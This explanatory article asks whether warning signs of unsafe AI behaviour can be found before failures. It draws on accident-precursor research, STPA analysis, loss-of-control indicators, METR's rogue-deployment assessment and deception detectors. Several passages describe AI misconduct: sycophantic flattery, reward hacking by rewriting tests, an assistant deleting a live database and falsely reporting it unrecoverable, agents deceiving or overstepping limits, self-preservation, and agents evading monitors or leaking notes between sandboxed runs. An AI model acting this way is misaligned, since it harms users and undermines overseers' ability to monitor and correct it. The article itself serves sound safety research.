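# Whether signs of unsafe AI behaviour can be identified before a failure or only after one

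## Indicators, hazards, near misses and failures

A safety indicator is a measurable sign that should track how close a system is to causing harm. Airlines, nuclear plants and chemical works have long looked for such signs, largely because their worst accidents are too rare and too harmful to be their only source of lessons. Developers of artificial intelligence want indicators that show a model becoming dangerous while there is still time to stop. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can find these indicators before AI systems fail, or whether it takes failures to show which ones mattered. They disagree partly because they use the same terms for different things.

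### The basic terms

A car's worn brake pads are a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm but has not yet done so. One wet evening the car slides through a red light and stops a metre short of a cyclist. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. If the car had hit the cyclist, it would have been an incident. A month earlier, the same worn pads had weakened the braking, and the driver had needed an unusually long distance to stop. That was a precursor, an earlier event that shares part of its causal path with a serious failure.

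A leading indicator of safety can be read before harm occurs, as when a mechanic measures the thickness of brake pads. A lagging indicator counts harm that has already occurred, such as an insurer's total of collisions. That total means little until someone divides it by exposure, the amount of use that produced it, because three collisions are alarming in 10,000 miles but not in 10 million.

For AI, a common starting point is the vocabulary of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) distinguishes incidents from hazards by whether harm has occurred. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights, certain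 legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or series of events that "could plausibly lead to" any of these harms. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) kept both definitions.

Under this scheme near misses count as hazards, since they could have led to an incident. The thin brake pads and the slide through the red light therefore fall into the same category. That is fine for a regulator but awkward for anyone interested in prediction, because a mechanic can check the pads on any day, while a near miss has to happen and be noticed before anyone can record it.

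Other definitions of an incident differ from the OECD's. An AI agent (a model that takes actions through software tools instead of only answering questions) might escape its test environment and open a file it had no permission to read, only for an engineer to stop it before it does any damage. The OECD would class this as a hazard. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main alternatives. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, accepts "near harm" events, so it might list this one. The European Union's AI Act mainly requires reports of harm that has already happened, so the developer probably wouldn't have to report it. California's SB 53 does cover some conduct before harm occurs. This includes a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, but only outside a test designed to elicit the deception and only if the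 behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Incident counts from these sources therefore cover different kinds of events. A wider definition is more useful for studying early signs. It treats as an incident any event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or acted outside its permitted limits. The agent's escape is an incident under this definition, and also a near miss if the file could have enabled something serious.

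The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the record of a cross-industry project in the United States, defined precursors broadly as the conditions, events and sequences that precede and lead up to accidents. Its appendix, *A Note on Definitions* (2004), describes a near miss as a particularly severe precursor, an almost complete chain that is one further event away from an accident. Most precursors are much further from an accident, and all of them are ambiguous evidence. Something went wrong, which is a reason to worry, but no accident followed, which is a reason to think the system is sturdier than it looked. Two competent engineers can therefore study the same event and revise their views of the system's safety in opposite directions. Deciding what staff should report is difficult for similar reasons. If a company asks only for severe failures,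 it will miss the kinds of problems it did not anticipate, and if it asks for everything, false alarms will accumulate until people stop taking the reporting system seriously.

Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, found that two influential documents on safety at refineries and chemical plants both used "leading" and "lagging" inconsistently. For example, a plant's managers can record the share of alarm tests that staff carry out on schedule, the share of alarms that fail when tested, and the number that fail in real use. An alarm that fails in testing is a leading indicator under one definition in a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, but a lagging one according to another passage in the same guide. The share of tests carried out on schedule doesn't show whether the alarms work, since a plant can test every alarm on time and discover that half of them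 are broken. Likewise, an AI developer can complete every planned evaluation of a model and get terrible results.

Hopkins concluded that whether an indicator is called leading or lagging matters less than whether there are enough events to yield a rate. A whole industry may have enough deaths in a year to chart, but a single plant can go many years without one, so its managers have to count something more frequent, such as leaks. A count of small harms is therefore a lagging indicator of those harms. It might also be a leading indicator of a larger one, but that has to be checked case by case.

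### What "identified before failure" can mean

Someone who claims to have identified an indicator before failure may be claiming any of three things, and they call for quite different evidence.

An engineer may deduce an indicator from an analysis of the system. Brake pads wear away with use, and once the lining has gone, metal rubs on metal and the car takes longer to stop. This makes pad thickness worth measuring even before any car has crashed. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, similarly defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that an assumption on which safety depends has broken or become dangerously weak, and derives indicators from those assumptions. Such a deduction shows how a failure could happen but not how often, and it covers only the causes that the analyst thought to include.

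The claim may instead be that someone observed the indicator in tests. Suppose a garage brakes cars hard on a test track and finds that those with thin brake pads need more distance to stop. The test shows a relation between pad thickness and stopping distance, but it doesn't measure injuries. Its relevance to ordinary driving depends on how closely the track resembles the road. Tests of AI have the additional problem of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is, or may be, being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

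The hardest claim to support is that past outcomes show the sign predicts harm. The evidence would be records from a large fleet showing that cars with thin brake pads crashed more often. This is the best evidence of the three, but it is available only after some cars have crashed, so "before failure" here means before the next failure.

Investigators often try to recover such evidence afterwards through a look-back search, which means searching old records for a kind of behaviour that a later failure has shown to matter. These searches can make warning signs seem clearer than they were. Leveson holds that warning signs always precede a major accident but may be recognisable only in hindsight. The National Academy of Engineering lists hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an accident that observers should have seen it coming, among the reasons people underrate how hard it is to recognise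 the signs beforehand. Suppose that 10 cars in a fleet of 10,000 crash in a year, and that all 10 had squealing brakes. To an investigator who examines only the wrecks, the squeal looks decisive. But if 2,000 cars in the fleet squeal, a squealing car's chance of crashing is 10 in 2,000, or 0.5%, against 0.1% for the fleet as a whole. The squeal is evidence of higher risk, but 199 of every 200 warnings based on it would be false. Investigators need the records of the cars that did not crash to work this out.

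### Four ways to be surprised

After almost any disaster, someone says there were warning signs. This can refer to at least four different situations, and a remedy that suits one can be useless for another.

Some signs of unsafe behaviour are missed because nobody has thought to look for them. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) collects possible examples for AI. An assistant with a persistent memory can store misleading text from one conversation and retrieve it in a later one as if it were established knowledge. A developer who tests each reply in isolation may find nothing wrong. The paper synthesises other people's research and does not estimate how common the problem is, and a danger starts to leave this category once somebody has described it. The remedy is a wider search: analysis of how the system could go wrong, testing by outsiders, and a reporting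 channel for odd events that fit no existing category. Collecting more metrics of the kind already tracked will not reveal these signs. According to Leveson, NASA's Space Shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month just before it lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003, and none of them helped to predict the loss.

One organisation may recognise a hazard while others remain unaware of it. In 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood their approach instructions, descended too early and flew into a mountaintop near Washington, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning those at other airlines. A way to share near misses would have helped TWA, and AI has few such systems. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking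 near misses in AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries and judged that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

**People knew the sign but did not measure it.** In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. The company began a full rollback four days after the rollout started. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of the tests that decided whether a model could launch tracked sycophancy. This is the easiest of the four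 situations to fix. The developer has to build the test and give it weight in the decision to release, which OpenAI then set about doing.

**NASA measured the sign but did not understand it.** The direct cause of Columbia's loss appears to have been a piece of insulating foam that came off the external tank during launch and pierced the heat protection on the left wing. NASA had monitored and analysed foam damage for years, and had observed strikes on 65 of the 79 missions for which it had images, about 82%. As flights kept returning safely, engineers and managers came to see the strikes as normal rather than as a warning. A sign that appears on four flights in five cannot identify which flight will be lost, but it can still indicate a danger to all of them. Ten years before the accident, Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck had calculated the risk of burn-through from foam damage and concluded that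 it deserved some attention. NASA needed a theory of what the strikes could do more than it needed another measurement. Ideally, it would also have decided which readings would count as bad news before so many flights had returned safely.

The GPT-4o update had a smaller version of this problem. In trials with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI took that as a good sign. But people often like being agreed with, so both a better model and a more sycophantic one would be expected to get high approval, and OpenAI could not use that measurement to tell them apart.

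**People understood the sign but did not act on it.** Two years before the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, an audit noted most of the problems that led to it, including leaking valves, bad pressure gauges and unsafe filter cleaning. Union Carbide did not make sure that anyone fixed them. Leveson recounts that a similar accident killed one person at the plant the year before the disaster, and that this also led to no changes. When the plant's refrigeration unit was turned off, probably to save money, staff raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to match, and so lost their early warning. The remedy for this kind of failure is to name a person who must respond to a given reading and give them the power to stop the work. Better detection would not have helped at Bhopal. Companies may also have a reason to avoid recording warnings, because written proof that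 they knew of a precursor may increase their liability after an accident. The National Academy of Engineering notes that some organisations therefore prefer to pass on such news by word of mouth.

Real cases tend to be mixed, and OpenAI's also falls partly under this heading. Some of its expert testers had said before launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the numbers were favourable. Whether the company failed to act or failed to understand is debatable, since the testers had sensed a problem but not identified it.

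Only the first situation, where nobody had thought of the sign, is direct evidence that indicators cannot be found in advance. Bhopal is not such evidence. When someone cites a disaster to show that people learn only from failure, it is worth checking whether the people involved did not know of the sign, or knew of it but had no test for it, misinterpreted it or were unwilling to act on it.

AI also has a type of failure and a type of monitoring that a refinery does not. Reward hacking is getting a high score on a task in a way its designers did not intend, as when a coding model told to make a program pass its tests rewrites the tests. Kasneci and Kasneci group it with other cases in which a system optimises a stand-in for the goal instead of the goal itself. This is a problem for safety indicators because they are also stand-ins. Chain-of-thought monitoring looks for signs of trouble in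 the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. It can give warning before any harm occurs, but only to the extent that the written reasoning reflects what drives the model's behaviour.

There are three main views on when useful indicators can be identified. The first is that engineers can work them out in advance by analysing how a system is built and what its safety depends on. The second is that people learn them from failures, because until something has gone wrong nobody can tell which of thousands of signs mattered. The third is that this lesson may come too late, because there may be no warning shot (a failure serious enough to reveal a danger but limited enough to survive) before the first critical failure (one so severe that nobody can recover and correct the mistake).

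## The view that indicators can be worked out in advance

Before a major accident, safeguards have usually been weakening for months or years as managers cut costs and staff find shortcuts, until some ordinary event sets off the disaster. Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that if accidents happen this way, someone can detect the weakening while it is happening. The people who designed the safeguards know, or could write down, the conditions they depend on. They can then check whether those conditions still hold.

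Her indicators are specific to one system. Companies have spent decades looking for a few general indicators, such as the size of the maintenance backlog, that would warn of accidents across a whole industry. They have made little progress, and she suspects that such indicators either do not exist or do not work very well.

### From assumptions to warnings

All engineering involves assumptions about how a system's parts, users and surroundings will behave. The idea of monitoring these assumptions comes from a planning method that RAND, an American research organisation, developed mainly for the US Army. Leveson applies it to TCAS, a device on most airliners that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. Its designers assumed that no airliner would fly faster than 600 knots, so they required it to cope with two aircraft closing at up to 1,200 knots. They also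 assumed that traffic might reach 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile by 1990 (about 24 aircraft within five nautical miles) and would not exceed that for 20 years. Many of the device's calculations depend on that density, so somebody has to redo them if traffic exceeds it. Counting aircraft is enough to show whether it has, without waiting for a collision.

Analysts can find such assumptions systematically with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). They name the losses they want to prevent, such as a mid-air collision, and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls what. It might show, for instance, that an airline trains its pilots, a controller on the ground instructs them, and TCAS issues them advisories. For each control action, the analysts ask how it could be unsafe. Someone might fail to take it, take it when it is dangerous, take it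 too early or too late, or stop too soon or carry on too long. They then work out what could cause each of these, such as a pilot's false belief about the state of the aircraft, and list as assumptions whatever must be true to rule out those causes.

Each entry on the list needs a record of how and when someone will check the assumption, and what they will do if it no longer holds. After the loss of Columbia, for example, NASA set up an independent authority to review technical decisions about safety. The authority would stop being useful if its reviews took so long that engineers began to bypass it. Lengthening approval times are therefore a warning, and the response is to find the cause while engineers are still submitting their work. Leveson wants people to agree on the response beforehand, since those who receive bad news under pressure tend to explain it away. She also suggests that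 someone other than the project's manager should be responsible for acting.

Many assumptions need little attention. Designers can enforce some physically, with an interlock that makes two events happen in the right order. Others can fail only after a particular change, such as a new type of aircraft entering the airspace, so staff can wait for that change before checking. Leveson calls such a change a signpost. Sometimes the data needed to check an assumption already exist. Thomas and Malmquist (2018), in *A Systems Engineering Approach to Safety Performance Indicators and Accident Causality*, describe a scenario in which a pilot wrongly believes that the automatic throttle is holding the plane's speed, and raises the nose when the plane is already too slow. The design assumed that the two pilots would switch off their flight directors, which display steering guidance, at the same time.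 An airline can test this assumption by comparing the two settings in its routine flight recordings.

The 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, shows what such checks might have caught. The designers of TCAS had decided that when TCAS and the ground controller gave conflicting instructions, pilots should obey TCAS. This relied on airlines to train their pilots to do so, and the air traffic system also relied on having two controllers on duty. According to Leveson, the Swiss centre handling the two planes had been breaking the staffing rule at night for a while. The airline involved had long failed to train its pilots to put TCAS first, and apparently nobody was making sure that it did. Checking the staff rota and the training syllabus would have revealed both problems before the collision. Leveson identified these assumptions in hindsight, but the design had depended on them from the start,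 so they could have been identified without an accident.

There is less evidence about how well the method works when nobody knows in advance what the accident will be. Leveson reports a trial at a drinking-water treatment plant, where Dokas and colleagues used an extension of STPA to look for warning signs. They found 43, of which the plant was already using only six. The plant added 14 to its safety system because managers and staff considered them important. So the analysis can find signs that experienced people have missed but consider important once they see them, though the trial does not show that any of those signs predicted an accident.

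### Plausibility instead of likelihood

A list of this kind can get very long. People usually shorten it by estimating how likely each event is and dropping the improbable ones. Leveson thinks this is a mistake, partly because the estimates are often terrible. Boeing assumed the 787's lithium-ion batteries would fail once in 10 million flight hours. They failed twice in the first 52,000, nearly 400 times the assumed rate. Estimates can be reasonable when a design closely resembles older ones with a long record, but a new technology has no such record. Estimates also tend to leave out human error and bad management decisions, which nobody knows how to quantify.

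Analysts commonly estimate a hazard's likelihood before they have studied how it could come about. People tend to judge an event improbable when they can't think of a way for it to happen. Analysts may therefore underestimate a hazard they haven't studied, and the low estimate may lead them never to study it.

Leveson instead asks for a yes or no answer on whether an assumption could plausibly fail within the system's lifetime. She would leave out a meteorite hitting an aircraft, since this has never happened and nothing has changed to make it more likely. Every assumption that could plausibly fail goes on the list, and those whose failure could cause the most severe harm matter most.

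She concedes that plausibility is a stand-in for likelihood, but claims that a coarse judgement leaves less room for error than a figure such as 0.00000035, which looks far more exact than it is. The drawback is that two equally severe hazards get the same priority even if one is a thousand times more common. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, allow analysts to add probabilities but report better results from expert knowledge of engineering, management and psychology.

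The case against probabilities is stronger for AI than for aircraft. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) considered calculating the probability that a company loses control of its AI agents, but found that they couldn't. There is no agreed way to break the path to such an event into steps, there have been no catastrophic cases from which to estimate a rate, and tests of how models tend to behave are too immature to make up for this. They instead applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI company, assembled from public documents, whose coding agent can change the company's own software.

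Carlucci and colleagues identified indicators that a company could measure, including the delay between an alert and someone's intervention, the number and age of exceptions to security rules, and the amount of agent-written code per human reviewer. They also identified an obvious warning sign: when a company replaces one model with another, its monitors are still calibrated to the old one, so checks that used to work may fail. They had no operational data and could not say whether any of these problems occurs in practice.

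### A worked example: separate test runs

Suppose a company tests a coding agent on 1,000 tasks. Each task runs in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and the company assumes that one run cannot affect another.

A thousand runs count as a thousand pieces of evidence only if they are independent. If every 20 runs share a folder and succeed or fail together, the company has something closer to 50. The limits on the agent also depend on the runs being independent. An agent with one hour per task could leave notes or a password for a later run, and so work on something for much longer than anyone intended. A monitor that examines each run in isolation might see only harmless fragments.

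The analyst next asks whether the assumption could plausibly fail. Perhaps all the sandboxes download software through the same cache, or use the same account on an outside service, or write to a common log that agents can also read. Any of these would be enough to put the assumption on the list, without anyone guessing how often agents would take advantage. The record might then look like this:

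| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Separate test runs cannot affect each other |
| How to check | Plant a random string in one run and search for it in the others. Compare each new sandbox with a clean copy. Repeat some tasks in a different order and see whether the scores change |
| When to check | Before every large batch, and after any change of model or test infrastructure |
| What to do if it fails | Stop the batch, discard the results since the last clean check, and close the shared route before restarting |
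| Who acts | An engineer who is not responsible for the launch date |

If the planted string turns up in another run, the assumption that runs are isolated has already failed, although perhaps nothing bad has happened yet. A growing number of shared services would be an earlier sign. If engineers had approved three exceptions to the isolation rule in January and 40 by June, that would justify a review even if no string had leaked. The planted string can reveal ordinary data leaks between runs, but an agent might pass on information by a route the search does not cover.

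### Seven indicators and five warning levels

During the Cold War, American intelligence analysts listed what an enemy would probably do before attacking, such as moving forces or building up equipment, and watched for those signs. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) adapt this approach to AI in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They define loss of control as a hypothetical state in which a system has gone so far beyond its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the unwanted results. They call a behaviour to watch for an *indicator*, and a documented case of it an *indication*.

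They developed seven indicators with the help of four closed meetings of AI companies, researchers and policy experts in 2025, along with interviews and two simulated crises:

- **Scheming:** secretly pursuing a goal that conflicts with the operator's while appearing to cooperate.
- **Manipulation:** singling out vulnerable users or poorly supervised settings and exploiting them.
- **Deception:** systematically giving people false beliefs, by misstating facts or leaving them out.
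- **Self-preserving behaviour:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining access, permissions or outside help beyond the permitted limits.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing a mistaken goal that happened to give the right results in training.
- **Model and behaviour drift:** gradually becoming less truthful, less sound in reasoning or less compliant with safety rules over the course of use.

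A scale with five warning levels above a baseline then turns sightings of these behaviours into an overall assessment.

| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
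| 3, high | Several real incidents with a consistent pattern, two or more indicators together, or signs that grow more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4, severe | Widespread real incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Failed controls, ineffective corrections and harm on a large scale, or a system successfully pursuing its own goals with spreading effects |

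A company or government could use such a scale to agree in advance what it will do at each level, as countries do with terrorism alerts. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, and their leading example shows how hard it would be to determine. In 2025 a coding assistant deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, created more than 4,000 fake user records, and falsely told its user that the data could not be restored. They classify this kind of behaviour as deception, self-preservation and scheming. The case seems to fit level 4 because it combines three indicators with concealment and real harm, but it also seems to fit level 2 because it was isolated and quickly contained. The answer depends on whether level 4 requires all of its conditions or only some, which is unclear from the wording.

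Some of the seven indicators can also be measured more directly than others. A company can log unexpected network connections or requests for permissions, so it has a fair chance of spotting unauthorised resource acquisition, but it has to infer scheming from other evidence. All seven are meant for general-purpose AI systems as a whole, while Leveson would expect the useful indicators to vary with each company's arrangements. The list might serve better as a set of hazards from which to start her kind of analysis.

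The Institute based the list partly on behaviour that researchers and companies had already seen. Levels 3 and above describe things going wrong in real use or getting worse, so they give advance warning only of still larger failures. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that by level 4 the systems may already be in wide use and may act faster than people can respond.

### Means, motive and opportunity inside four companies

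A company is safe from its own AI agents if they cannot do serious damage, would never try, or would be stopped by its safeguards. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined these three possibilities at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), under the headings of means, motive and opportunity. It wanted to know whether agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

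Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and confidential information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, got approval for the confidential details it wanted to reveal, and then published an overall assessment that the companies could not veto. It assessed companies rather than single models and did not time the assessments to product launches. This suits the danger being assessed because a company's staff can use a model internally well before its public release.

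METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the evidence. To assess agents' means, or capabilities, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. Agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

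To assess motive, METR considered the incentives that training creates, the companies' own adversarial tests and a catalogue of incidents. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had finished. But METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power outside artificial scenarios. As for opportunity, the most capable models had to write out their reasoning to manage hard tasks, so monitors could read it. Monitoring in practice had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, though its quality varied.

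METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. An agent could not have hidden a large deployment from an active company investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. A breach in July 2026 tested that forecast. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise late in the year.

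This is probably the best example so far of the advance approach applied to AI. METR identified which protections against a rogue deployment were weakening without waiting for one to happen. It also reached a fairly precise finding, that the remaining safety margin depended mainly on what agents could not yet do. But the assessment still relied partly on failures. METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour and to tests of models' tendencies, so much of what it knew about motive came from agents that had already misbehaved.

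The assessment was also a pilot that depended on the companies' cooperation. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the release of its information. Companies could also redact confidential details, and METR mentioned redactions only where it considered the omission highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says that its need for good working relationships affected the assessment's design and some of its own judgements, including how hard it pushed back on redactions. It stands by its findings, but an arrangement that companies can leave at will falls short of the independent responsibility that Leveson recommends.

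### Assumptions that nobody notices

Analysts can list only the assumptions they notice, and those that seem too obvious to mention may most need checking. For example, an engineer who has never thought about the software cache that test runs share will not write down that the runs must not communicate through it, so nobody will check whether they do.

People who apply these methods to AI acknowledge the problem. Carlucci and colleagues expect that different analysts working from the same documents would find different hazards. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses Leveson's theory of accidents to trace how people could lose control of an AI system. It focuses on the simple case of one controller and one controlled process, and does not yet fully deal with systems that contain several agents, modify their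 own training, or have no single controller. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues also leave open whether their framework would apply to AI more capable than humans.

A capable agent might also adapt to how it is monitored, a difficulty that older industries mostly do not face, since metal fatigue does not adapt to the inspection schedule. An indicator that worked last month could then look fine because the agent has learned what the monitors check. One of the methods that Carlucci and colleagues used does not allow for this, because it assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions.

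Leveson accepts that no analysis will be complete, but thinks it is still worth aiming for completeness. She warns against the alternative of collecting large amounts of data and hoping that some of it proves useful, as the shuttle programme did before it lost Columbia.

She also points out that people can often protect against a hazard without knowing all its causes. Engineers at Fukushima built the sea wall to withstand the events they considered likely. If they had also designed the plant to keep some power after a breach, they would not have needed to predict how the breach would happen. In the test-run example, the company could erase and rebuild the whole environment after every batch, including everything the sandboxes share. This would remove most of what one batch might leave for the next, even if nobody had thought of how it could be passed on. It would be slower and more expensive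 than closing one known gap, and someone would still have to recognise communication between runs as a hazard.

When an accident happens that no indicator foreshadowed, Leveson wants the organisation to add the missing indicator and find out why the analysts left it out, because the same flaw in their analysis may have hidden other assumptions. This is sensible, but it relies on failures to complete the list of indicators. Leveson and Thomas say that after a loss it is "rather late" to discover which assumptions were false.

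## The view that failures are needed to find indicators

Leveson uses failures to correct a list of indicators that analysts have already drawn up. Others think most of the list has to come from failures, because people cannot imagine much of what will go wrong with a new technology until it does. They also argue that a correctly guessed sign is of limited use until someone knows how often it precedes a failure and how often it is a false alarm, which nobody can measure without some failures to study.

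### What developers do not imagine

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020), which introduced the AI Incident Database, argued that even well-meaning developers fail to imagine what can go wrong once people use their systems. Aircraft all operate in much the same setting, but people can use AI almost anywhere, so a list of known dangers is always out of date. In one case the paper cited, a facial recognition system in China identified a woman as a jaywalker because her picture was on the side of a bus, and she was publicly shamed. In another, a social network's automatic translation turned a user's "good morning" into "attack them", and police arrested the user.

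On this view, a failure at one company can give other companies a leading indicator. For example, an engineer who reads about the bus can add pictures of people on vehicles to the safety tests for a self-driving car. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, add that models may show unexpected abilities after release, leading to kinds of incident that nobody was checking for.

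The developers in these examples did not imagine the failures, but they may have been able to. If someone had asked the camera's designers where a face might appear without the person being there, they might have thought of advertisements within minutes. McGregor did not count how many of the archived incidents someone had predicted, so it is hard to say how often developers could not have imagined the failure.

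In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), the British sociologist Barry Turner gave a deeper explanation of why people miss the signs, which the retrospective article *Barry Turner* sets out. An organisation begins with accepted beliefs about its hazards and takes precautions to match. During what Turner called the incubation period, which often lasts years, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, and people either do not notice them or misunderstand them. Eventually something sets off the disaster and exposes a gap in defences everyone had thought secure. After the rescue, an inquiry leads to revised beliefs.

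Turner gave several reasons why the events go unnoticed. People concentrate on a smaller problem that hides a larger one, or dismiss complaints because they come from outsiders. Information gets lost among many people and a lot of noise. Staff ignore safety rules or do not know them, and some rules are out of date. People are also reluctant to fear the worst.

A hotel's night porter might know that a fire door sticks, while the accountant knows that the contract for servicing the alarms has lapsed and a guest has complained of a burning smell near the lift. Each of them sees only a minor nuisance. After a fire, an inquiry brings the three facts together, and they look like an obvious warning. Turner described this as turning an ill-structured problem into a well-structured one, and he cautioned against judging the people involved too harshly in hindsight.

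Kasneci and Kasneci suggest that people come to rely on an AI system more with every satisfactory answer, even if it has not become more reliable. Severe failures may be too rare to correct this excess trust, so it may go unnoticed until it causes serious harm. They propose this as a mechanism and do not estimate how common it is.

Turner's evidence only partly supports the view that failures are needed to find indicators. Someone had smelled burning in the hotel, and outsiders in his cases had complained. Turner also noted that powerful groups decide which hazards are officially recognised. An organisation may therefore need a disaster before it believes a sign that somebody has already found.

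Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, pointed out that inquiries examine only the systems that failed. Many hotels probably have sticking doors and lapsed contracts but never burn down.

### What it takes to test an indicator

Three numbers determine how useful a warning sign is. The hit rate is the share of failing systems that show it, the false-alarm rate is the share of safe systems that show it, and the base rate is the share of all systems that fail.

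Suppose 1 system in 1,000 will fail, and a sign appears in 90% of the failing systems and 5% of the safe ones. Among 100,000 systems, the results would be as follows.

| | Will fail | Will not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the sign | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Does not show it | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,085 systems that show the sign, 90 will fail, so a system that shows it has about a 1.8% chance of failing. The same calculation in probabilities is (0.9 × 0.001) ÷ (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.018. False alarms outnumber correct warnings by about 55 to 1 because safe systems are far more common than failing ones. For half of the warnings to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

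The sign is still informative. A system with it is about 18 times as likely to fail as the average system, while a system without it has about a 1 in 9,500 chance of failing. If an investigation always prevented the failure, investigating every system with the sign would be worthwhile whenever a failure cost more than about 57 times as much as an investigation. An engineer could easily justify spending an hour on the logs, but cancelling a product launch each time would be much harder to justify.

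Investigators who study only failures have data only for the "Will fail" column, so they cannot measure the false-alarm rate. They would find the sign in 90 of the 100 failures even if 90% of the safe systems also had it, in which case the sign would not help distinguish the two groups. A developer whose systems have never failed can count how often the sign appears in systems that seem safe, but cannot measure the hit rate.

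A few failures are not enough to establish a sign's hit rate, the share of failures in which it appears. If a sign was present in all of three failures, its true hit rate could still be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. The lower limit rises to 74% after ten out of ten and 90% after thirty out of thirty. If one system in 1,000 fails, it would take about 30,000 systems to produce thirty failures. A company that releases a few models a year will never collect that many failed models, although it might collect thirty failed conversations in a day.

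The figures also have to come from the population the indicator will be used on. *Doctor, what does my positive test mean?* describes a prenatal screening test for chromosomal abnormalities. A positive result is correct about 2% of the time among young mothers, for whom the condition affects 1 pregnancy in 1,000, but about 34% of the time in a relatively high-risk group. Similarly, an AI indicator whose warnings are rarely correct for ordinary chatbots might be correct much more often for agents with a higher failure rate, even if its hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same.

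Security agencies have faced this problem with lie detectors. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considered an imaginary workforce of 10,000 that included 10 spies, and assumed a test more accurate than the research supported. If examiners set the test to catch 8 of the spies, 1,606 people would fail, and the agency would have to find the 8 among them. If examiners set it so that only 41 people failed, 8 of the 10 spies would pass.

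Even those figures depended on staged failures, because most of the 57 studies the Council used to estimate accuracy involved mock crimes. Volunteers in such studies know which event they are lying about, and little happens to them if they are caught. The Council concluded that the polygraph was almost certainly less accurate when agencies screened real employees. It also warned that spies might learn to beat the test, and they have more reason to try than volunteers do.

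### Deception without reliable examples

AI researchers are in much the same position with deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, consider detectors of strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. To evaluate such a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not have enough.

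One difficulty is that apparent deception may be a reflex. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. The model is probably responding to the name, much as an opossum plays dead in response to a threat, and isn't trying to make Alice believe anything in particular. Apparent deception may also be role-play. Experimenters often get models to lie by placing them in a fictional situation that encourages it, and a model may treat this as an instruction to act a part. A prompt can also change what the model takes to be true, in which case its false statement is an honest mistake.

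If researchers used the model's written reasoning to decide which examples are deceptive, they would label as honest any deception that the model did not write down, and could not tell whether their detector worked on it. They could train a false belief into a model and then have it lie about that belief, but they would still have to establish that the model held it. Cases from ordinary use are less artificial, but usually have several innocent explanations.

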